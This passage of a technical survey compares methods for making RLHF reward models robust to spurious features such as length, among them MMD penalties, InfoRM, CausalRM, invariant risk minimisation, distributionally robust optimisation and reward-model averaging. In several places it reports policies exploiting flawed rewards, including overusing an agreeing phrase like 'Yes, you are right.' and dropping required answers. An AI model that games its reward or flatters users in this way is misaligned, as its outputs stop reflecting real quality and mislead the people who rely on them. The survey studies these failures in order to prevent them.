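where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes many smooth functions of the reward, compares their averages in the two bins, and reports the largest gap. With the usual choice of functions it is zero only if the two distributions match, so it also detects differences that a correlation misses. In a conditional version, the penalty compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones.

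In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80 per cent of training pairs and the rejected response in 20 per cent. After PPO against an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The basic penalty lowered this to 62.6 per cent and the conditional penalty to 19.8 per cent. The user had suggested the correct answer in these prompts, so the test measures overuse of a phrase, not whether the policy endorses false claims.

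The conditional version did not always perform best. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music. On Yelp reviews, the conditional version reached at least 97 per cent in every test, while the ordinary reward model got between 59 and 79 per cent. On IMDB film reviews that mentioned the concept, the conditional version averaged 57.6 per cent, compared with 73.9 for the ordinary model and 88.0 for the basic penalty. Wang and colleagues leave the explanation for future work.

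### When independence removes real signal

Veitch and colleagues prove that the independence condition an invariant score satisfies depends on how the feature and the label came to be related. In preference data, the text influences the label. An outside factor may also affect both the feature and the label. For example, people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and mark more reviews as helpful. In that case, an invariant score is independent of cheerfulness. If the feature and label are instead related because only some combinations of them entered the dataset, the score may be independent of the feature only among items with the same label. Enforcing the wrong condition may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary.

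Length and quality can also have a common cause in preference data. For example, a careful writer's answers are more often correct and also longer. Suppose that half of the pharmacy company's answers are correct, and that 80 per cent of correct answers are long, compared with 20 per cent of incorrect ones. The table shows a score that tracks correctness alone and the closest score that is uncorrelated with length.

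| Answer | Correctness alone | No correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0.4 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect, long | 0 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect, short | 0 | 0 |

The first score is counterfactually invariant, since padding an answer would not change it. But long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.2, so a penalty on dependence between score and length would apply to it as if it were biased. The score in the second column averages 0.2 for both groups, but it isn't invariant because it adds 0.6 for brevity. A policy trained on it might well start leaving out doses.

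Full independence has an even greater drawback. If the score depends only on correctness and length, equal distributions require it to give a correct long answer the same score as an incorrect short one, which is the comparison that matters most often here. In practice, the penalty is only one term in the loss, so training balances it against the others.

The conditional penalty would do no harm in this example if the preferred answer were always correct and the rejected answer always incorrect, because a correctness score would then be constant within each group. With noisy labels, the score varies within each group. Developers therefore need to know why length and quality go together before they choose a penalty, and they can't learn this from the comparisons alone. The choice is easier for features they want to exclude on principle, such as a person's race. Veitch and colleagues point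 out that plain independence is then equivalent to demographic parity, a standard definition of fairness.

### Limiting how much the reward model can use

A developer who can't name the spurious features could instead limit the total information that reaches the score. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced this approach to RLHF, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended it. They place a narrow set of latent variables $S$ between the text $X$ and the score, and aim to maximise

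$$I(S; Y) - \lambda\, I(X; S \mid Y),$$

where $Y$ is the preference label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards latents that predict the label. The second charges for everything else they retain about the text.

Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so InfoRM uses bounds. For each latent variable, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, draws a random value from that normal distribution, and computes the score from the draws. Each latent variable costs

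$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\big).$$

A latent with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ is pure noise and has no penalty, while one with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ carries a clear signal and has a penalty of 2.3. The network will keep a feature only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

This removes information that doesn't predict preference, but it can keep information that predicts preference without causing it. In the pharmacy data, length usually predicts the winner and is easy to measure, so it would probably remain. Judging correctness requires much more of the text, so a tight limit might even remove correctness before length.

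Miao and colleagues report large gains from InfoRM in dialogue. They used GPT-4 to compare policies trained with InfoRM against policies trained with a standard reward model and no KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policies won between 40.5 and 75.5 per cent of comparisons and lost between 8.6 and 20.1 per cent, depending on the language model. But when the standard policies were trained with a KL penalty, the InfoRM policies lost more often than they won on harmlessness prompts for two of the four language models.

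They also noticed that responses GPT-4 had flagged as exploiting the reward lay far from the starting model's responses in the latent space, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. Subtracting a multiple of this distance from the reward is a form of pessimism. On Llama2-7B, it beat InfoRM alone by 39.2 to 16.3 per cent on harmlessness, but only by 28.2 to 24.2 per cent on helpfulness.

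### Two latent parts and an adversary

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM with a second set of latent variables. They call their method CausalRM, though it has nothing to do with the propensity-weighting method of the same name described earlier. It works as follows:

1. The language model turns the prompt and response into a representation $h$, and an encoder splits this into a "causal" part $z^c$ with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ with 512.
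2. A linear layer computes the reward from $z^c$ alone.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct $h$ from both parts together, so that the encoder can't simply throw information away.
4. An adversary tries to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's learning signal before it reaches the encoder. The adversary therefore improves at predicting preferences while the encoder learns to hide them from it.

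The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c \mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_{nc} \mathrm{KL}_{nc} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, the KL terms are InfoRM's information penalty applied to each part, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss. The adversarial model in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* also hid information from a classifier, but the hidden information was the user's goal.

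Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on maths and on dialogue, then tested them on data from the same source and on other datasets. They also compared CausalRM with GoalRM, which adds a contrastive loss on the network's representations. The last two rows give results on maths problems for policies trained against each reward model.

| | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
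| Reward model, maths, same source | 67.9% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Reward model, maths, shifted | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Reward model, dialogue, same source | 70.6% | 70.8% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Reward model, dialogue, shifted | 59.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Policy, maths, same source | 67.8% | 48.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Policy, maths, shifted | 83.1% | 49.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

CausalRM has the best average in every row, but its lead over the standard reward model under shift is only 2.6 points in both subjects. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 6.3 on the algebra set Algebra222. But it barely changed on MT-Bench and fell slightly on the maths sets MATH and ASDiv and on SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit. GoalRM's policies come within 1.5 points of CausalRM's, so most of the improvement over the standard policy doesn't require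 a causal split.

The difference is larger in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of preferred and 20 per cent of rejected responses in the dialogue training data, then made it equally common in both at test time. On data from the same source, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points relative to a version trained on clean data, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM also beat ODIN and the MMD penalty, even though the phrase to ignore was specified in advance for both. But a planted phrase is an easy case because it is unrelated to quality by design, so a model can ignore it without losing useful information.

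The most convincing evidence that CausalRM responds to a core feature comes from a test that changed only the final answer in maths solutions. When a correct answer was made wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1 per cent of cases, compared with 65.0 per cent for the standard model and 29.1 per cent for InfoRM. When a wrong answer was made correct, the rewards rose in nearly the same percentages of cases.

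### Why does the split work?

The adversary may not help, because it removes from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts preference, which in many datasets includes length. The two parts together must still preserve length to keep the reconstruction loss low, so length is likely to end up in $z^c$, the part that determines the reward. Only the penalty on information in $z^c$ discourages this.

Yet removing the adversary made the reward more sensitive to length. The standard deviation of the average reward across length bands rose from 0.03 to 0.13. So the adversary did help, but the usual argument for it doesn't explain how.

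Other ablations, in which Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method, suggest that its robustness depends on the information penalties. With both penalties removed but the split and the adversary kept, accuracy on the planted-phrase test fell from 70.6 to 46.0 per cent, worse than guessing. The split's own contribution is less clear, because the figures reported for CausalRM without the split are identical to InfoRM's. If they come from the same run, the models being compared also differ in the weight on the information penalty, which was 0.1 for InfoRM and 0.001 for CausalRM.

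That difference may also have contributed to InfoRM's collapse as a training signal. Its maths policy reached 48.0 per cent, below both the 67.8 per cent from the standard reward model and the policy's starting score of 66.9 per cent. The policy increasingly left out the required boxed answer during training, so many of its solutions counted as wrong regardless of their reasoning. This fits the editing test, in which InfoRM's reward usually did not fall when the boxed answer became wrong. Yang and colleagues used the settings that InfoRM's developers recommend, and a weaker information penalty might have avoided the problem on maths. The two reward models differed in accuracy by less than 2 points, which did not predict the 20-point gap between their policies.

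### What can the data identify?

We should be cautious about inferring from the name "causal" that $z^c$ contains the real causes of preference. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that if independent hidden factors generate the data and a learner sees only the data, infinitely many other sets of factors mix the original ones completely and yet generate exactly the same data.

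For example, let content $c$ and style $s$ be independent standard normal variables. Then $(c+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-s)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and standard normal. If these two mixtures were the basic factors instead, the same texts would appear with the same frequencies, so no one could tell from text alone which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues also trained over 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the factors.

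*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores the structure of real data, which may favour the right solution in practice. Reward models also have preference labels, which the theorem doesn't cover. But those labels show only which combination of features predicts preference in the training data, so if length is part of that combination, they give no reason to move it to the non-causal part. ODIN avoids this problem by supplying the length of every response.

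Data from several environments could also help. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered, up to a reversible recoding, if the environments differ enough, and only in their spurious features, and if the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them. But their training loss doesn't use environments, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they trained.

Length goes with correctness in only one of the pharmacy company's two starting models, which is a reason to use them as environments. But if one model is also correct more often, the environments differ in a core feature, and forcing the representation to look the same in both would discard real signal, just as forcing independence from length does.

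### Asking judges for their reasons

The judge is another source of information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collect a short reason from the judge with each comparison. Their method, ReCouPLe, has so far been tested only on simulated robots, where the judge compares two recorded movements instead of two texts.

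A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable encoder turns each movement into a vector $\phi$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Both parts, $\phi_\parallel$ and $\phi_\perp$, contribute to the reward. The Bradley–Terry loss applies only to the contribution from $\phi_\parallel$, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, a second term pushes the contribution from $\phi_\perp$ to be equal for both movements. A third term prevents the contribution from $\phi_\parallel$ from making up the whole reward.

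In the main test, a robot arm had to pick up or place the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, and the reason given for each preference was that the cube was larger. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model trained on both tasks ranked 60.0 per cent of picking pairs and 82.0 per cent of placing pairs correctly. The stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 82.0 and 94.0 per cent. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an extra prediction target did about as well as the ordinary model, so the gain depends on how the reasons enter the loss. In a version with four tasks, ReCouPLe helped less and did slightly worse than the ordinary model on one of them.

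ReCouPLe's result probably depends on its two environments (the picking and placing tasks) as well as on the reasons. The encoder learns what to represent along the direction for "larger", and with the picking task alone it could represent redness there without making any errors. The placing task rules that out because it pairs the same reason with the opposite colour.

Not every comparison needs a reason. Accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was still 78.3 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. That would make the approach practical for language models, where a pharmacist might write "gives the correct dose" next to some of the choices. But the reasons in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. People don't always know why they prefer something, and a judge who is biased towards long answers may sincerely say that the longer answer is more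 thorough.

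## Do methods for out-of-distribution generalisation help?

ODIN and CausalRM are designed to keep certain information out of the score. Methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation start from the training data instead. Some look for patterns that hold in several settings, some train for the worst mixture of the available cases, and some average over more models or more kinds of response. Most of the reported gains in preference learning are a few points. Several are at least as large on familiar data as on unfamiliar data, so it isn't always clear that they reflect better robustness.

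### Patterns that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), needs training data from several environments. It looks for a representation of the input for which a single predictor is optimal in every environment. The practical version minimises

$$\sum_e \left[\mathcal{L}_e(r) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}_e(s\,r)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

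where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the loss in environment $e$ and $s$ multiplies all the scores. If larger or smaller scores would reduce the loss in one environment, the reward model isn't optimal there and incurs a penalty.

The pharmacy company's two starting models can serve as the environments. The longer answer is more correct in 80 per cent of pairs from one model and 40 per cent of pairs from the other. A reward model that uses only length fits the pooled data best when it scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, which predicts that the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time. The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is 0.41 × (0.6 − 0.8), or −0.08, in the first environment and +0.08 in the second. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training stops there. IRM squares each slope separately, so they can't cancel. A reward model that scores correctness ranks every pair correctly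 in both environments, and both slopes approach zero as its scores grow.

Unlike the penalties on score distributions described earlier, IRM allows one starting model to be correct more often than the other. But it requires judges to behave alike in every environment. If the company used pharmacists and patients as its environments, IRM would discard caution as unstable, although both groups care about it.

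Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, apply a related idea to DPO. Their method, CausalDPO, differs from the similarly named one of Le, Nguyen and colleagues. They tested it on recommendation, where a language model reads a user's history and predicts the next item. Nobody labels the environments, so CausalDPO infers them:

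1. A linear layer compresses the language model's internal representation of each example.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the compressed examples, and each example receives a degree of membership in every cluster.
3. An MMD penalty, like the one described earlier for reward models, pushes the policy's outputs for preferred items to have the same distribution in every cluster.

The three main tests changed item popularity, the time period, or which items users had been shown. CausalDPO scored 17 per cent higher on average than the best competing method. The absolute differences are small because the task is very hard. On Yelp data, CausalDPO ranked the correct item in the top ten in 1.53 per cent of cases, compared with 1.02 per cent for the best competitor. On book ratings, it scored roughly three times as high as plain DPO and took 20 per cent longer to train.

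On Yelp, the inferred clusters matched item popularity, which was the feature that shifted. In chat data, the clusters may not match the feature that shifts. If clusters of pharmacy questions followed topic, each might contain equal numbers of pairs from both starting models. The longer answer would then win 60 per cent of the time in every cluster, and length would look like a stable cause of preference. Matching outputs across topics could also do harm, since some topics have one clearly best answer and others have many acceptable ones.

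### Training for the worst mixture

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss on the worst distribution in some set around the training data. If each training example has a group label, the set can contain every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture is then the single group with the highest loss, so the method minimises that group's loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied this method, group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and found that large networks also needed strong regularisation or early stopping, because a network that fits every training example has no high-loss group left to improve. Group-robust preference optimisation applies the same principle to preference data with group labels.

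Without group labels, a developer can let the weights of individual examples vary and charge for moving them. Suppose example $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the data and a loss $\ell_i$. The worst-case shares $q_i$ maximise

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence of the new shares from the old ones and $\tau$ is its price. Define $Z = \sum_i p_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ and $q_i^* = p_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}/Z$. Then $\ell_i = \tau\log(q_i^* Z/p_i)$, and substituting this into the objective gives

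$$\tau \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$. The worst case is therefore $q^*$, and the robust loss is

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[\exp(\ell/\tau)\big].$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with reward in place of loss and $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) derives the version with a fixed limit $\rho$ on the KL divergence, which adds $\tau\rho$ to this expression and minimises over $\tau$.

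Suppose that 90 per cent of prompts have a loss of 0.3 and 10 per cent have a loss of 1.5. The ordinary loss is 0.42. With $\tau = 0.5$, the unnormalised weights are $0.9\,e^{0.6} = 1.64$ and $0.1\,e^{3} = 2.01$, so the rare group's share rises from 10 to 55 per cent and the robust loss is 0.65. This share depends heavily on $\tau$, and is 17 per cent at $\tau = 2$ but over 99.9 per cent at $\tau = 0.1$.

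The weights depend on loss, which can be high because a group is rare and neglected or because its labels are wrong. If the 10 per cent were mislabelled pairs, training would concentrate on the mistakes. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels that gives high-loss pairs less weight instead of more. With the same numbers, it would cut the high-loss group's share from 10 to 1 per cent. Both methods are called robust DPO, so a developer needs to know whether the high-loss pairs are neglected or mislabelled before choosing between them.

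Ordinary disagreement has a similar effect to mislabelling. When the true reward difference between two responses is 2, one judgement in eight favours the lower-scoring response. Even a perfect reward model has a loss of 2.13 on those judgements and 0.13 on the rest. At $\tau = 0.5$, the minority judgements receive 88 per cent of the weight, and training shrinks the reward difference from 2 to 0.67. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit every comparison, the KL form multiplies every true reward difference by $\tau/(1+\tau)$, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. It can therefore improve the ranking only when limits on the model or the data make some errors unavoidable, because it can then change where those errors fall.

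### What robust training has achieved

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applied DRO to reward models, PPO and DPO. It limited the total variation distance, the share of weight that the worst case can move from one set of examples to another. With this limit, called the radius, set to 0.2, the rare group's share of the weight in the example above could grow from 10 to 30 per cent. With a radius of 1, all the weight in each training batch goes to its hardest pair.

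They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The results are averages over five runs.

| Radius | Overall | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 45.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 44.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 33.5% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

The best overall gain is 0.6 points, and the two scores being compared have standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. This gain is slightly optimistic because the radius of 0.2 was the best of six on the benchmark itself. Doubling the radius would have lowered the score by 11 points.

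The improvement in reasoning is larger but may not reflect better judgement. In a run that Mandal and colleagues broke down by subset, one of the seven reasoning subsets rose from 47.7 to 61.7 per cent, while no other subset changed by more than 5 points. That subset is probably the maths one, where the layout reveals the correct solution, as described earlier.

Robust DPO improved ranking accuracy from 61.1 to 64.4 per cent on MT-Bench at its best radius, and from 69.2 to 70.6 per cent on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also raised accuracy on the training distribution from 60.9 to 64.5 per cent. Protecting against shift would normally reduce accuracy there somewhat, so the method may be improving training more generally. At the radius that worked best on the training distribution, accuracy on HHH Alignment fell to 64.5 per cent.

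Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, add DRO to REBEL, an alternative to PPO. REBEL draws two responses from the current policy $\pi_t$ and trains the next policy to minimise

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^{2}.$$

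This makes the change in the responses' relative log-probability match $\eta$ times their difference in reward. The KL version weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(e^2/\tau)$, where $e$ is the gap between those two quantities. A version based on the chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to losses above a threshold, which it recalculates for each batch.

In their main test on language models, Sahu and Wells trained policies on HelpSteer2 prompts, with a reward model as the judge, and tested them on HH-RLHF. A policy won a test pair if training had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With 1 billion parameters, the win rate was 73.8 per cent for REBEL, 76.4 for the KL version and 77.3 for the chi-squared version. With 8 billion, the rates were 75.0, 77.3 and 78.0. The gains exceed the reported uncertainties of 1 to 1.5 points, and robust versions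 of DPO also beat plain DPO. However, the test measures the probabilities that a policy gives to existing responses, which may be a poor guide to the quality of the responses it writes.

Sahu and Wells prove that, in a linear setting, the robust solution can be estimated about as efficiently as an ordinary one. The proof assumes that the responses differ in every direction of the feature space, under every distribution in the set. This assumption is close to the overlap condition for preference data, and reweighting can't make it hold where it fails.

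Jin and colleagues apply DRO within responses. Their baseline, RTO, is a form of PPO in which a DPO-trained model supplies a reward for each token. Their method, DRTO, splits each response into spans at tokens the policy gave a probability below 5 per cent, and gives more weight to spans with high loss. It splits at these tokens because they often mark a new step in the reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 maths examples.

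| Test | RTO | DRTO, KL | DRTO, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 73.2% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition-style problems) | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% |

The chi-squared version gained most on GSM8K, the test closest to its training data, and least on the Spanish translation of the same problems. Its gain on MATH-500 was 22 problems out of 500, from a single training run. Cutting responses into spans seems to matter, because the same method applied to whole responses reached only 18.6 per cent on MATH-500.

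On code, DRTO scored 8 to 10 points higher than RTO on MBPP (short Python problems) and 2 to 3 points higher on LiveCodeBench (harder competitive programming problems). But plain supervised fine-tuning scored about as well as DRTO on both, so DRTO's advantage is due in large part to RTO being a weak baseline.

### Averaging reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine them, in the hope that their errors cancel. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pre-trained network and averages their weights to make one model. This works because networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be connected by a straight line in weight space along which performance remains good. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually produce a useless model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than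 a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues report that, in summarisation, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. Suppose the error in a score has a part that all the models share, with variance 1, and an independent part, also with variance 1. Averaging ten models' scores reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.1, but even a thousand models would leave it above 1. Averaging the models' weights has a similar effect when those weights are close together. If longer answers usually win in the training data, every model will learn to reward length, and averaging won't remove that error.

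Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM doesn't remove all spurious correlations, as Montti reported in *Search Engine Journal*. A later experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) illustrates this limitation. All the reward models in the experiment scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and PPO increased the policy's bias faster with WARM than with InfoRM or RRM.

### Training on responses from many models

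More varied training data might reduce shared errors. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested this with Precog-RM, a model that predicts whether an AI agent will complete its task. Because Precog-RM predicts an objective outcome instead of a preference, the effect of new source models is easier to separate from the effect of changes in judges.

An agent's attempt consists of actions and the observations that follow them, such as a database query and its result. A frozen text encoder turns each action and observation into a vector, and a small trained network turns the whole sequence into a single point. To make predictions on a new task, Precog-RM needs a few labelled attempts at it, usually four successes and four failures. It averages the points in each group and checks which average is closer to a new attempt. Gill and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with three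 language models, each of which made 50 attempts at each task. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure.

When neither the task nor the language model attempting it (the source model) was in Precog-RM's training data, AUROC was 0.795 after training on attempts by one source model and 0.835 after training on attempts by two. Adding the second closed more than half of the gap to the AUROC of about 0.86 for source models in the training data. The second source model added more attempts but no new tasks, and the larger quantity of data is unlikely to explain the gain. Adding another model's attempts raised AUROC by only about 0.01 for source models already in the training data, compared with 0.04 for an unseen one.

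New benchmarks gave the opposite result. In the table, the untrained network has random weights but receives the same labelled examples of each new task.

| Test benchmark | Trained on this benchmark | Trained on the other two | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 0.923 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 0.879 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.793 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

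Training on the wrong benchmarks gave worse results than no training. Gill and colleagues suggest that this training overwrote useful structure in the original text vectors. A single model trained on all three benchmarks did nearly as well on each as the specialised models.

If preference data behave in the same way, the pharmacy company should collect answers from several starting models, which is cheap, but should not expect those answers to help its reward model generalise to a new subject. Varied sources may also help less during policy training, because the policy can drift towards answers that no source model would produce. Similar source models might produce answers with the same patterns, so the benefit depends on whether the sources differ in the correlations that the reward model would otherwise exploit.

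### Reasoning before scoring

A reward model usually scores a response in one pass through the network, and some qualities may be too hard to judge that way. Checking a long calculation, for example, takes many steps in sequence, whereas length and layout are easy to detect. A model that measures correctness poorly relies on spurious features such as these, so letting it reason in writing before scoring could make it more robust.

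In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for value models, which predict how likely a policy is to succeed from a partly written answer. They cite theoretical results that a transformer of fixed depth can't compute some value functions in one pass, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, but can if it writes intermediate steps. They trained one-pass value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The error barely changed with size but varied sharply between runs. Value models that reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 10 improved more with size and varied less.

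Shan and colleagues also report better generalisation to unfamiliar data and better policies on maths. But a value model must predict what a particular policy will do next, and they found that even GPT-5 was a poor value model without enough information about the policy. A reward model sees the finished answer, so one pass may more often be enough.

The benchmark results given earlier are mixed for reward models. Skill-RM did slightly better than the one-pass Skywork model on RewardBench 2 and slightly worse on RM-Bench. Written reasoning can also rationalise a bias, as a human judge's stated reasons can. The case for written reasoning is strongest where the model can actually check something, such as by recalculating a dose.

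### Does ordinary training do as well?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised OOD methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented every method the same way and gave each the same tuning budget. No method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about 1 point on average. They also argued that a rule for choosing settings is part of any OOD method, because a developer doesn't have data from the future environment to tune on.

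Of the preference experiments above, the one on robust reward models comes closest to this comparison, and its 0.6-point gain fits the same pattern. Mandal and colleagues took most settings from earlier work, with minimal tuning, so the experiment isn't a full test. A full test would give ordinary and robust reward models equal tuning budgets, choose their settings without the test data, and compare them on several held-out languages, subjects and source models.

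*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear setting, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that relies on spurious features can satisfy the invariance condition and have a lower loss than the correct one.

Two spurious features can combine into one that looks invariant across two environments. Suppose the environments are pairs of responses from two starting models. In the first, winners exceed losers by 0.6 on length and 0.2 on the number of headings. In the second, they exceed losers by 0.2 on length and 0.6 on headings. The sum of the two features is therefore 0.8 higher for winners in both environments. If the sum also varies by the same amount in both, it will look like an invariant cause of preference. Pairs from a third starting model would reveal the error if their winners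 were shorter and had fewer headings than their losers.

Responses differ in length, headings, tone, hedging, citations, flattery and much else, so two or three environments are unlikely to be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with nonlinear models, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant on the training environments and still behave like an ordinary predictor on data far from them. Training a policy pushes its responses towards such data.

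None of the preference experiments above tests this result directly. The agent experiment varies the number of source models but uses no invariance penalty. CausalDPO uses one, but it infers its environments, so we don't know how many spurious features differ between them. Researchers could test the theorem by planting several known spurious features in preference pairs and increasing the number of environments one at a time.

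### When the real shift lies outside the set

DRO protects only against distributions in the set that the developer chose. With the KL form, the worst-case share of an example is its original share multiplied by a positive number. If the pharmacy data contain no questions about children's doses, the share of those questions stays at zero after reweighting, for any value of $\tau$. A larger set would only put more weight on the hardest questions about adults.

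Sets based on the Wasserstein distance avoid this limit because they allow the examples themselves to change slightly. The developer must then decide which texts count as close together. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and may reverse the correct judgement, while a full paraphrase may leave it unchanged. Mandal and colleagues list the design of a suitable distance for text as an open question.

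A change of judges can also fall outside the set of shifts that the worst-case guarantee covers. In another experiment, Sahu and Wells trained small policies with a reward that was 10 per cent anger and 90 per cent fear, then tested them on other mixtures, up to pure anger. The robust policies kept more of their reward as the mixture changed, and the chi-squared version was the most stable. But the guarantee doesn't explain this result, because the KL and chi-squared versions only reweight the training pairs, and no reweighting can turn a score for fear into a score for anger. Robust training may have helped by making the policy optimise the original reward less strongly, as a larger KL penalty would. The right comparison would be an ordinary policy with a tuned KL penalty.

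The fall to 46.4 per cent on RewardBench shows that making the set larger isn't a safe response to this uncertainty. A developer can instead hold out a whole language, subject or source model, and choose the radius based on how well the reward model performs on it. If the company holds out Yoruba and accuracy stays high, it has some reason to trust the reward model on another language with little training data, but almost none to trust it on children's doses.

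## How can a reward model estimate what it does not know?

Robust training covers only the shifts that a developer anticipates, and an ordinary reward model's score does not show when a response falls outside them. Several methods add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Most need much less compute than training another reward model, but they all depend on the network representing unfamiliar responses differently from familiar ones.

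### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can train $K$ reward models with different random seeds, and perhaps on different resamples of the data. The ensemble's reward is usually the average score, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac1K\sum_k r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

All the reward models in the ensemble are fitted to the training data, so their scores tend to be similar for responses like those in the data. For other responses, the scores depend more on each model's random starting point, so they can vary more between models.

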